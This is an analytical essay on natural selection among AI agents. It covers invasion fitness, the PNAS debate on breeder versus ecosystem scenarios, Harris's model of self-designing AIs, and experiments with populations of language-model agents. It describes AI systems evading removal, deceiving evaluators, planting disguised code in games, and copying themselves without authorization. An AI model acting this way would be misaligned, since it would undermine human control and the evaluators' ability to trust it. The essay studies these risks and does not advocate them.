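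The argument needs choices that can vary by small amounts, such as quantity or effort. If agents have only a few possible actions, a slight distortion may not change anyone's behaviour and so neither help nor harm.

### Whether rivals can see each other's goals

In the market example, the payoff-maximizer retreats because it knows its rival's goal. If it didn't, it would produce 1/3 as usual. The biased newcomer would produce 0.458 and earn 0.095, less than the 0.111 that residents earn from each other, so it would die out. This dependence on knowing a rival's goal is the main objection to the results on distorted goals. Economists including Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and also Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, showed that payoff-maximizing can be evolutionarily stable when nobody can observe goals. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge this.

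The distortions return even when goals are only partly observable. Suppose rivals recognize the newcomer's goal in some pairings and mistake the newcomer for a payoff-maximizer in the rest. A bonus of q/4 benefits the newcomer only if rivals recognize its goal more than 53% of the time, but a bonus of q/25 does so even if they recognize it only 10% of the time, because it reduces the newcomer's payoff so little when hidden. Heifetz and colleagues obtained the same kind of result in this market, and also when each agent sees the other's goal with a limited random error.

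Rivals may not need to know each other's goals. If the same two agents trade repeatedly, and each chooses the best response to the other's last output, their outputs approach 1/2 and 1/4 within a few rounds. The payoff-maximizer reduces its output in response to how much its rival produces, and it doesn't need to know why the rival produces that much.

Observation also lets impostors profit. If an agent appears to have the q/4 bonus but secretly maximizes its payoff, its rival cuts output to 1/4. The impostor then produces 3/8 and earns 0.141, more than an agent that really has the bonus. This resembles Hanson's revised prediction, in which agents profess one set of values and hold another. The advantage lasts only while rivals can't tell the difference, and repeated trading would soon reveal the impostor's lower output.

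Even when goals are completely hidden, these results support payoff-maximizing behaviour more than they support claim (c). In a population of payoff-maximizers, a simple program with no goal that always produced 1/3 would earn exactly as much as a payoff-maximizer.

### Agents that meet their own type

The reply based on hidden goals assumes that agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull examined non-random meetings in 2013, and Lehmann and colleagues set out the resulting goal function. If an agent meets its own type in a fraction k of pairings beyond what chance would produce, selection favours behaviour that gives a weight of 1 − k to the agent's payoff against its actual partner and a weight of k to the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. Lehmann and colleagues compare this second part to Kantian morality, since it evaluates an action by what would happen if others did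 the same.

In the market, agents with this goal each produce 1/(3 + k). At k = 0 this is 1/3, the same as payoff-maximizers produce. At k = 1/2 it is 2/7, and each agent earns 0.122. A rare payoff-maximizer in that population would produce 0.343 and earn only 0.118, because half of its partners would be other payoff-maximizers that also produced too much. Selection therefore doesn't favour payoff-maximizers here, even though goals are hidden.

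The phrase "aims at replication" is also ambiguous. In this example, an agent that tries to maximize its own copies in each pairing loses, but one that tries to maximize copies of its *type*, and understands how often it meets that type, would choose an output of 2/7 and do as well as the residents. If a company filled a marketplace with copies of one agent, those copies would often meet each other, so a replication-maximizing goal might survive there only if it counted the copies' success along with the agent's own.

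### Language models that read each other's programs

AI agents may be able to observe each other's intentions unusually well, because they can exchange the programs that control their behaviour. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when comments and revealing class names were removed, and 84% of the time when all names were scrambled. Predicting a program's moves is easier than identifying the goal of the agent that wrote it, but a rival may only need to predict the moves.

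In the main experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs under three sets of instructions. All three told it to maximize its final score.

- The *payoff-maximizing* agents were simply to be efficient and strategic and to defend their score.
- The *cooperative* agents were to cooperate whenever possible, avoid deception and defend themselves if necessary.
- The *deceptive* agents could mislead opponents, including through the way they wrote their code.

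Each pair of agents played ten matches. Between matches, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and then rewrite its own. During a match, each program could also read the other's current code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the experiment ten times for each pairing in two games. The first was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as for the paired cooperators and defectors. The second was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

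They then put the average scores into the replicator equation to calculate which type would spread.

| Game | Result of the calculation |
|---|---|
| Coin Game | payoff-maximizing agents take over from every starting mix |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperative and deceptive populations are both stable |

Agents given the plain instruction to maximize thus won one game and lost the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depends on the starting mix, as in the market where the first type to arrive stays. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, are effective and easy to program. Good play in the Coin Game requires more complicated reasoning about space and time.

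The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, although some made elaborate plans. One planned to use a program that simulated its opponent's next move and to disguise it as a slightly improved version of a simple greedy rule.

These results are only indirect evidence about selection. No agent copied itself, and the calculation assumes that the average scores for each pairing stay fixed as the mix of types changes. Because every agent had instructions to maximize its score, the experiment compares ways of pursuing a score and doesn't test a goal of maximizing replication against an unrelated goal. It does show that adding cooperation to the instructions can help a type persist among self-interested rivals.

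Reading an opponent's program can also substitute for meeting one's own type. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compared their code with the opponent's and cooperated if the two were similar enough. Pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Both programs in each pair came from the same model and instructions, so the test doesn't show whether such programs could resist a newcomer that imitated their code to exploit them.

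### A goal that adapts to any environment

Claim (c) is most plausible for very capable agents in changing environments, where Hanson expected a simple, explicit aim to work better than a mix of habits. An agent that aims to replicate could copy itself quickly where crowding removes agents at random, and cut its costs where crowding lowers prices.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how training could produce such an aim. A system has no habit suited to a new kind of task, but if a general motive leads it to the right action anyway, training strengthens that motive. General motives are useful in many tasks, so training strengthens them more often than narrow ones, just as language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing every text. But the essay adds that training may not be varied enough to favour general motives. If developers use only a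 few ways of assigning reward, a few narrow motives can earn as much reward as a general one.

The cost of planning also affects which agents selection favours. Suppose an agent with fixed habits leaves 1.10 copies in a familiar month and 0.70 in an unfamiliar one. A planner leaves 1.05 in both, because it always finds a good action but spends some of its income finding it. The long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms of these monthly numbers, so the planner grows faster only if more than about one month in ten is unfamiliar. Crowding that reduced all these numbers by the same factor would not change the threshold.

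An agent that plans towards a goal could also save computing time by relying on habits in familiar conditions, as the essay notes, but it would have to recognize when to override them.

That requires the planner to know which actions lead to more copies. It may not find out until months later, whereas an agent that pursues earnings or customer ratings gets feedback after every job. If the planner misjudged half of the unfamiliar months and also left only 0.70 copies in those months, nearly one month in five would have to be unfamiliar for it to beat the agent with habits. More capable agents would presumably make fewer such errors, and cheaper computing would reduce the cost of planning.

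Neither change would single out replication as the final goal. The agent that wants to translate every book could plan just as well and would copy itself for as long as copies were useful to it. It would behave differently from an agent that aims at replication only where replication conflicted with translation. Selection would then favour the agent that chose replication, by an amount that would depend on how often such conflicts arose. Capable agents may also change their goals by thinking about them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls this kind of reflection the most important influence that the original model leaves out.

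Greater intelligence doesn't automatically solve the problem of rivals' responses. The payoff-maximizer in the market calculates perfectly and adjusts to every situation, and an agent committed to high output exploits that flexibility. A replication-maximizer that foresaw this could also commit itself, for example by leaving its trading to a delegate that valued market share. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to delegates too, so in almost every game a player gains by appointing one whose goals differ from its own. If the delegate's profits paid for more delegates, the agents that multiplied in the market would want market share, even though a replication-maximizer had designed the first of them.

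## Who or what selects among AI agents

In the trading examples, earnings determined which agents multiplied. Today people still make most of the decisions about which AI agents multiply. Developers choose which models to train further and which versions to release, and customers choose which agents to run. As long as people keep that control, they can decide what selection favours, but if they lose it, the agents' environment will determine that instead.

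### Breeders and open environments

*Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, describes two scenarios. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criterion for success and control copying. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

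Genetic algorithms, in use since the 1960s, are a clear case of breeding. The programmer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them and makes altered copies of the best. Nobody scored the programs in Tierra, which makes it an equally clear case of an ecosystem.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to rewrite it and tests the new version. Because the agents get better at coding, they also get better at improving themselves. Müller and his co-authors think such methods bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He regards the system as a breeding programme because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

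### A test score as an optimization principle

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents, gives them all the same coding test every week, and copies each type in proportion to its score. If the residents score 60, a newcomer that scores 66 multiplies by 66/60 = 1.1 a week. Once the newcomer takes over, the old type multiplies by only 60/66, or about 0.91. A type grows whenever its score is above the population's average, so the sign condition holds, the test score is an optimization principle, and claim (b) is true by design.

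Under such a test, an agent that could copy itself quickly if left alone gains nothing, because the developer makes all the copies.

A developer's test provides a fixed score only if an agent gets the same score whatever other agents are present. If the developer ranks agents by contests between them, the results may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. DeepMind had to deal with this problem when training AlphaStar, even though it controlled all the copying. Nobody scored the bacteria that competed for tryptophan, but their break-even concentrations predicted which strain would win. Whether a fixed score exists therefore doesn't depend on whether people control copying. Agents in an open environment have a fixed score if they affect each other only through one price, but may not have one if they can also rob or imitate each other.

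There may also be several breeders. Suppose one company runs 600 agents and selects for accuracy, while another runs 400 and selects for friendliness, and each copies only its own agents. Each company's score predicts which type wins among its own agents, but no single score predicts the outcome for all 1,000, because the most accurate type and the friendliest type both persist.

### Domesticated and feral AI

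Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, had already argued against evolutionary forecasts of selfish AI in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. So we can't infer from Lewontin's conditions that selection will favour selfishness.

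They call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and say it "goes feral" if it regains that control. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but his conclusion about selfish AIs requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners for a purpose.

Boudry and Friederich also draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, individuals inherit traits from only a few parents and differ from those parents by small, undirected changes. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from rival systems, replace whole designs at once and can partly predict the effects of their changes. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent AIs outside human control might plan their own evolution in the same way, so selection among them might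 not be blind either.

Planning changes which types of AI appear, but doesn't stop them from competing. If an AI designed successors to translate books, and a rival's successors earned more and bought more computing power, the translators would still lose share. Planning would protect the translators' goal only if they could foresee and counter such rivals.

As Boudry and Friederich stress, domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. An army that selected AI systems for their ability to kill would be domesticating them. The argument is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the people who control copying want harmless agents and can recognize them.

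### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI* criticized the comparison with domestic animals. In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry that condenses *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, along with a reply.

One disagreement is about whether selecting AIs for intelligence makes them harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction, while developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may help the AIs escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability at one task need not bring a drive to dominate, but a chess program has far fewer ways to affect its own copying than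 a general agent that can write code and use the internet.

The effect of selecting for intelligence depends on how intelligence correlates with evasiveness among the available agents. If the correlation is 0.3 and a developer keeps the top tenth on an intelligence test, the chosen agents will be about half a standard deviation more evasive than average, even though the developer didn't select for evasiveness. If the correlation is negative, because more capable agents also follow instructions better, the same procedure makes the population easier to control.

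The two sides also disagree about what happens when control is spread among many people. When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller and his co-authors argue that later users may undo a company's selection for docility. For example, suppose a company releases 90% of its docile versions and 30% of its manipulative ones. If users make two copies of each docile version and eight of each manipulative one, the docile type leaves 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 copies per original version and the manipulative type leaves 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the manipulative type makes up a growing share despite the company's screening.

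Boudry sees this as breeding by many people, some of them with bad intentions. Farmers and dog owners also selected without central direction and produced many different breeds. He therefore thinks that having many selectors makes it less likely that all AIs will evolve towards selfishness. The earlier example of two companies supports his point about diversity, but only because each company copied its own agents. If everyone draws from a shared pool, the type that the most active copiers prefer may dominate it.

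Both sides agree that attempts to remove feral AIs would favour those hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The research centre's summary states that this will happen unless control is perfect, which is slightly too strong. Suppose ordinary self-copying agents grow at 0.4 a month if left alone, and evasive ones grow at 0.3 because hiding uses some of their resources. Defenders remove ordinary agents at a rate m and evasive ones at a fifth of that rate. Once m exceeds 0.125, evasive agents grow faster than ordinary ones. At m = 0.5, ordinary agents decline at 0.1 a month while evasive agents grow at 0.2. But if m exceeds 1.5, both types decline. Control can therefore succeed without being perfect, provided that even the hardest type to remove declines, though defenders may not yet have encountered that type.

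Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, as with computer viruses. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. The evidence for this comes mostly from populations that survived, as it does for evolutionary suicide. Boudry also notes that human hunters drove several large species to extinction, but he thinks feral AIs would differ from those hunters because they would face capable, domesticated AIs.

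Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If an agent fails disastrously in one job out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 jobs has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Copies that do a million jobs a day would fail about ten times a day. Boudry concedes the risk in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

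Boudry argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. He also thinks that companies select against deceptive models by retraining them. That would mean deception does affect which versions survive, at least when companies detect it. Selection could also favor undetected deception if it improved a model's ratings, even if the model had no motive to deceive.

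Müller and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and, in some cases, without authorization. They say this copying did not result from evolution but could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

Müller and colleagues want regulators to act now because the worst outcome is the collapse of society. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores a technology's benefits, and cites opposition to nuclear power as an example of the harm precaution can do. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the dispute is mostly about how soon they could become a threat and how much damage they could do.

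### Which warnings need a maximum

None of these arguments requires an AI to have the goal of maximizing its own replication, and few require selection to maximize anything. The table lists what each claim requires.

| Claim | What must be true | Must selection maximize replication? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating and parasitism will arise among AIs that copy themselves freely | Cheats can grow while rare | No |
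| Incomplete control favours evasive AIs | Evasion prevents more losses than it costs | No |
| AIs bred for docility will stay docile | People copy the docile ones and can identify them | No |
| Self-copying AIs will divert resources that people need | Nothing else stops their growth before those resources run short | No, though selection may make the shortage worse |
| The surviving AIs will be the best possible replicators | A fixed measure of replication picks the winner under every constraint | Yes |

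The last row is step 5 of the common argument, and no argument in the PNAS exchange depends on it. *Evolvable AI* uses Tierra as an example of the danger, but Tierra is also evidence against step 5, because a parasite's success there depends on how many hosts are present.

The outcome in the row on shared resources depends on what limits the agents. Suppose they copy themselves at a monthly rate of 0.2 times the free fraction of the servers, and shut down at a monthly rate of 0.1. Their numbers settle when half the servers are free. If a newcomer copies itself twice as fast and shuts down at the same rate, it takes over and leaves only a quarter free. If defenders then double the shutdown rate, half the servers become free again. The research centre's summary states that an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert resources vital to people, but this isn't inevitable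 if people can limit its growth in other ways.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) asks AI readers not to make themselves evolve, because evolving replicators compete for resources such as chips and energy. It adds that under selection "what persists is what replicates". This is true of every settled type, including one whose members only replace themselves, so it doesn't imply that selection maximizes anything.

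In the title of their 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, the philosophers of science Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject a common explanation of the danger. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) lists their paper and Hendrycks's among warnings that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. The title's claim is compatible with invasion-fitness theory, because a harmful trait can spread if it saves money or pleases a customer, even if the agents that carry it don't seek power or copy themselves especially fast.

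### When AIs design their successors

A fixed score predicts the winner among types that copy themselves faithfully. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris asks what happens if people still decide how many descendants each AI gets, but the AIs design those descendants.

Most models of biological evolution assume that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. A population then tends towards a stable mix of types, though not always around the fittest one. For example, if one type leaves three offspring but only half inherit its abilities, it has 1.5 successful offspring per generation. A type that leaves two offspring, of which 90% inherit its abilities, has 1.8 and outcompetes the first. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a type does better if small changes to it do little harm.

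Harris replaces mutation with an endless branching tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, which may be very different from it, and no lineage returns to an earlier program. A program's *fitness* is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. They might base this allocation on objective test results or on their own judgement. Fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are running, so this is a breeder scenario in which each program has a fixed score.

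Even so, the program with the highest fitness may lose. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, and their successors are no better. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. If both lineages start at the same size, A's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing. B's lineage grows by 20% every generation and overtakes A's in the seventh. A's share then falls towards zero.

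Harris calls the relevant quantity the *lineage exponent*. It is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. The exponent is 1 for A and 1.2 for B. Its logarithm plays the same role as the long-run growth rate ρ, but applies to a whole lineage whose members may differ. A descendant's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's.

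Average fitness can fall towards zero, for example if each program can design only one successor, which has half its parent's fitness. In that case, people can set the rewards, but they have no better program to choose.

Harris studies two conditions that prevent this. Under *η-preservation*, every program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If f* is the upper limit of fitness among the programs the lineage can reach, the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is then at least ηf*. With η = 0.1 and f* = 5, this lower bound is only 0.5. Average fitness may also keep rising and falling forever.

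The stronger condition is *η-locking*: every program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only exact copies of itself. If this condition holds and f* is finite, average fitness converges to f*, and nearly all programs end up with fitness close to f*.

For example, let η = 0.1 and f* = 5 again. A locked program with fitness 4.9 multiplies by 4.9 every generation. An unlocked program with fitness 5 has five descendants, but at least a tenth of them are locked, so at most 4.5 remain unlocked. The best locked programs therefore take over, and selection reaches the maximum by filling the population with programs that no longer redesign themselves.

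Locking isn't enough if fitness has no upper limit. Suppose that 10% of each leading program's successors are locked copies, 20% are much fitter than their parent, and 70% have zero fitness. If the leaders improve fast enough, their latest successors outnumber all older programs. About 70% of the population then has zero fitness in every generation, even though average fitness grows without limit.

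High fitness also helps people only if fitter programs tend to be more useful. Harris proves that if a program's expected usefulness varies smoothly with its fitness and stays within limits, average usefulness settles at the expected usefulness of programs with fitness f*. The proof doesn't apply if one bad program can cause unlimited harm. If each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, the chance of at least one catastrophe within three years is about two in three.

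### Human judgement and objective tests

Harris then divides a program's fitness into a part that comes from real ability and a part that comes from deceiving its evaluators. He assumes that the two parts add together and that programs pass them on independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection drives both parts to their maximum. For example, suppose ability can add up to 8 units of computing power and deception up to 2. The population approaches a total of 10. Along the way, a deceptive program with slightly less ability (7 + 2 = 9) displaces an honest one with maximum ability (8 + 0 = 8).

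Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests that leave out human judgement, because they would remove this reward for deceiving people. He warns, though, that programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. An objective criterion can also favour other bad traits. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalized simulated agents for the text they produced, the agents' accuracy collapsed.

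The prediction of maximum deception depends on locking, an upper limit on fitness and independent inheritance. A more modest prediction, that deception will spread if it raises a program's fitness on average, doesn't depend on any of these. Evaluators could therefore keep deception from spreading by catching it often enough. If deception adds 2 units of fitness when it works but subtracts 6 when evaluators discover it, deceptive programs gain on average only if evaluators catch them less than a quarter of the time.

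Harris points out that his model is much simpler than real AI development. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, adjust their designs to what others do or combine parts of different systems. Any of these behaviors could make a program's success depend on its competitors, and people could then no longer assign it a fixed fitness.

### Feedbacks on self-copying agents

If AI agents copied themselves in an open environment, competition could affect them in several ways. The following table applies invasion-fitness theory to hypothetical cases, not existing agents. The last column assumes that each feedback acts alone.

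| Feedback | Does it affect all types alike? | Types that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing power | A rise harms every type, but harms heavy users most | Highest income per unit of computing power |
| Price of agents' work | A fall harms every type, but those with high costs become unprofitable first | Lowest break-even price |
| Removal by defenders | Yes if removal is random, no if some types are harder to find | Fastest growth if random, otherwise those that can withstand the most removal |
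| Theft by rivals | No, because thieves gain what their victims lose | Depends on which types are common |
| Human demand | Yes if total demand changes, no if buyers have different tastes | Those with the lowest costs, or several specialists |

Two changing prices may affect selection only through their ratio. Suppose an agent's only cost is computing power, and it needs h hours of computing per job. If a job pays p and an hour costs q, the agent makes a profit whenever p/q exceeds h. The type that needs the fewest hours therefore wins, however the two prices change.

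If agents have a second cost, a fixed score may no longer rank them. Suppose a job pays p and an hour costs q. Type A needs two hours per job, while type B needs one hour and a payment of 0.3 to a person who checks the work. With p = 1 and q = 0.6, A loses 0.2 per job and B makes 0.1. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.15, A makes 0.1 and B loses 0.05. If competition can produce both sets of prices, no fixed score can rank the two types.

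Defenders' tactics matter as much as their overall effort. In the example of ordinary and evasive agents, removal affected the two types differently, but each type still had a fixed score, the removal rate m at which it stops growing. This was 0.4 for ordinary agents and 1.5 for evasive ones. If defenders instead concentrate on whichever type is common, a rare type has an advantage because it is rare. Suppose they remove each type at a monthly rate of 0.3 for every 1,000 copies of that type, and nothing else limits its numbers. A type that grows at 0.3 a month when left alone then settles at 1,000 copies. A slower type that grows at 0.2 can still spread, and settles at about 670. Selection would preserve both types, and the faster one would not take over.

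If customers trust an agent more because many others use it, human demand can also favour whatever is already common, as with the incompatible message formats.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until it is measurable. They propose checking whether agents can create new instances, pass on changes, vary, respond to selection pressures and act on outside systems. The pressures they list include benchmarks, engagement, market performance and evasion. These checks would help a regulator recognize that a group of agents could evolve, but not predict which agents would spread.

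## What selection did in populations of language-model agents

In 2026 several research groups ran populations of agents built on language models, replaced the less successful agents with copies of others, and recorded which traits spread. Their results are relevant to the three meanings of "selection maximizes": (a) average growth rises, (b) a fixed score picks the winner, and (c) the surviving agents aim at replication. How much we can learn about these from an experiment depends mostly on whether its agents affected each other's success.

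### Twenty agents in an arithmetic market

Pilgrim and colleagues gave arithmetic problems, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), to populations of 20 agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each run lasted 25 rounds, with one problem per round. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

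An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent took its place. The new agent inherited a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. A language model rewrote the prompt, with instructions to vary it but no information about what was profitable.

One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. A neutral control had no money. Two random agents disappeared each round, and random members of the population supplied the prompts for their replacements. Each condition had ten runs. The profits in the last column follow from the payment rules.

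| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | −215 to +70 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | −209 to −60 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | none |

With the fine, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy, because five answers earn 500 and the one error among them costs 500. With the token charge, it breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, a level the average agent in the second market never reached. At 160 tokens it loses 60 a round and goes bankrupt after about 17 rounds, so selection was still acting when the runs ended.

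In the first market, selection weakened as accuracy rose. An agent that is right 85% of the time gains 25 a round on average, so it is unlikely to go bankrupt, and a more accurate type can spread only when a place opens up. Bankruptcies averaged 0.74 a round in this market, compared with 1.99 in the market that charged for tokens.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral control. That could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but rewriting may also tend to produce more elaborate prompts. If so, selection explains only part of the increase to 94%. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because it went against this tendency.

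### Why accuracy fell when nobody penalized it

Token use and accuracy are *correlated traits*. Agents that use more tokens tend to be more accurate, so selection on either trait changes both. Across 1,751 agents the correlation was 0.82. The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its steps, which uses tokens. If the relationship were exactly linear, agents one standard deviation below average in token use would be 0.82 standard deviations below average in accuracy.

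The prompts that spread in the second market told agents to act as "a silent calculator" or to show no reasoning. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. A forecaster could have predicted short answers from the payment rule alone, but would also have needed to know how the model does arithmetic to predict that the answers would be wrong.

No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. A harmful trait therefore spread without any agent trying to spread it. This shows that selection can produce selfish-looking behaviour in agents that don't have the goal of maximizing replication. It doesn't refute (c), because the experiment included no agents with that goal.

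Each agent's pay depended only on its own answers, so the design built in a fixed score and illustrates (b) but can't test it. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. Average profit rose in both markets, as (a) predicts when types don't affect each other, while the rules kept the number of agents at 20. A test of frequency dependence would need agents that affect each other's pay, for example by competing for a limited number of customers.

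### Language models that train their own offspring

In that market, the experimenters' program made all the copies. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze gave the models a larger part in their own reproduction and compared several ways of copying.

| What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the parent's weights | None | Copies, but no evolution |
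| A text that trains the offspring | Errors in writing out the text | Copying improved |
| Weights with random changes | The program that copies them | Collapse, an end to variation, or slight improvement |
| The parent's text and samples of its output | Errors in writing and sampling | Text copied almost exactly, knowledge only in part |

Exact copying of weights does not lead to evolution because it never produces a new type. If several different models copied their own files, selection could still favour one of them, but the process would end with the best of the original set.

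Hintze's population experiment used the second method, with models of about 27,000 parameters at the start. Reproduction took three steps:

1. The parent, given a fixed prompt, writes out a text of program code.
2. A sealed computing environment runs the code, which builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text.
3. The new model becomes a parent in turn, and any error in the text it received passes to its own offspring.

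The population had room for 100 models. Each model received a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations, used part of it for its own training, and then used 1 trillion for each offspring. Two mutations spread through the population.

| Type | Cost of training (trillions) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
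| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

Over 16 generations, the proportion of exact copies among offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%. The first mutation spread even though its carriers had fewer offspring than the ancestor, because far more of those offspring could reproduce. "Maximizing copies" is therefore ambiguous unless it means maximizing copies that can reproduce.

Selection acted through an approximately fixed score here as well. Each model's budget did not depend on what its competitors did, and a lottery among all the offspring filled the 100 places. The lottery reduced every type's output by the same factor, and selection maximizes *R0* under this kind of crowding. The number of exact copies per place rose from about 1 to 20. But about 2,000 copies then competed for the 100 places, so a model still left one successor on average, and (a) held only for the output before the lottery.

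In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how few resources their training used. A mutant that barely trained its model was selected in 99 of the 100 parent draws in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. This resembles evolutionary suicide, but the selection rule caused it, because a sterile type could not have spread by copying itself.

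### What selection left to drift

Hintze also followed three single lineages whose texts carried extra content. In each, the best of a few offspring became the next parent.

The first lineage carried a short story as a comment in its code. Selection favoured accurate copying that used fewer operations, and the number needed per copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. The story affected success only through its length. It lost its title and other words, and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

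The second lineage carried 100 facts, which its ancestor could recall perfectly. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

The third carried a small controller for a game of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. Only the game score counted, and the controller reached a perfect score at step 107. Meanwhile, a mutation doubled the computation needed for copying, from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion operations.

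Each result comes from one lineage, so the rates may not be typical. The contrast between the first and third results still matters for step 5 of the common argument. Both lineages consisted of self-replicating models, but the resources needed to make a copy fell by a factor of more than 20,000 when resource use affected success and rose when it didn't. A goal that didn't affect which models reproduced would be as free to drift as the story.

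### Selection against copying errors

When offspring inherited weights with random changes, some populations lost the ability to evolve. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out, but 12 stopped mutating. In all 12, the models had come to write the characters "#0" in the middle of the line of code that altered the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment that the computer ignored.

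A type that copies itself without mutating spreads because none of its offspring carries a new, fatal mutation. If a mutating type lost 40% of its offspring to such mutations, a non-mutating type that produced as many offspring would leave 1.67 times as many working ones. It would have this advantage even if a mutating lineage might eventually have found something better.

These models are a real example of the "locked" programs that let selection reach the highest possible fitness in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. But locking can also end improvement early. Hintze's populations had only 100 members, and none came close to a perfect score on the falling-block task at any mutation rate. The viable models averaged between 57% and 60%, up from 50%.

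Hintze tested the last method in the table on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. An offspring trained on 2 billion tokens from its parent kept about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training it took about two days on a data-centre chip. Evolving a population of capable models this way is therefore not yet practical.

### Programs that copy themselves and solve problems

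Replication can also evolve together with another function. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random machine-code programs, each 32 bytes long. These were not language models, and unlike Tierra, the system started without a working replicator. The programs were spread across 32 grids, and each grid had its own polynomial for them to calculate.

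When two programs interacted, the computer joined their code and ran it. A program spread if the run wrote its bytes over its partner's. A program that failed its grid's calculation had a 30% chance of being selected to interact. A program that passed had a chance of up to 100%, reduced if it calculated slowly. But passing did not copy the program, so it also needed code for copying itself.

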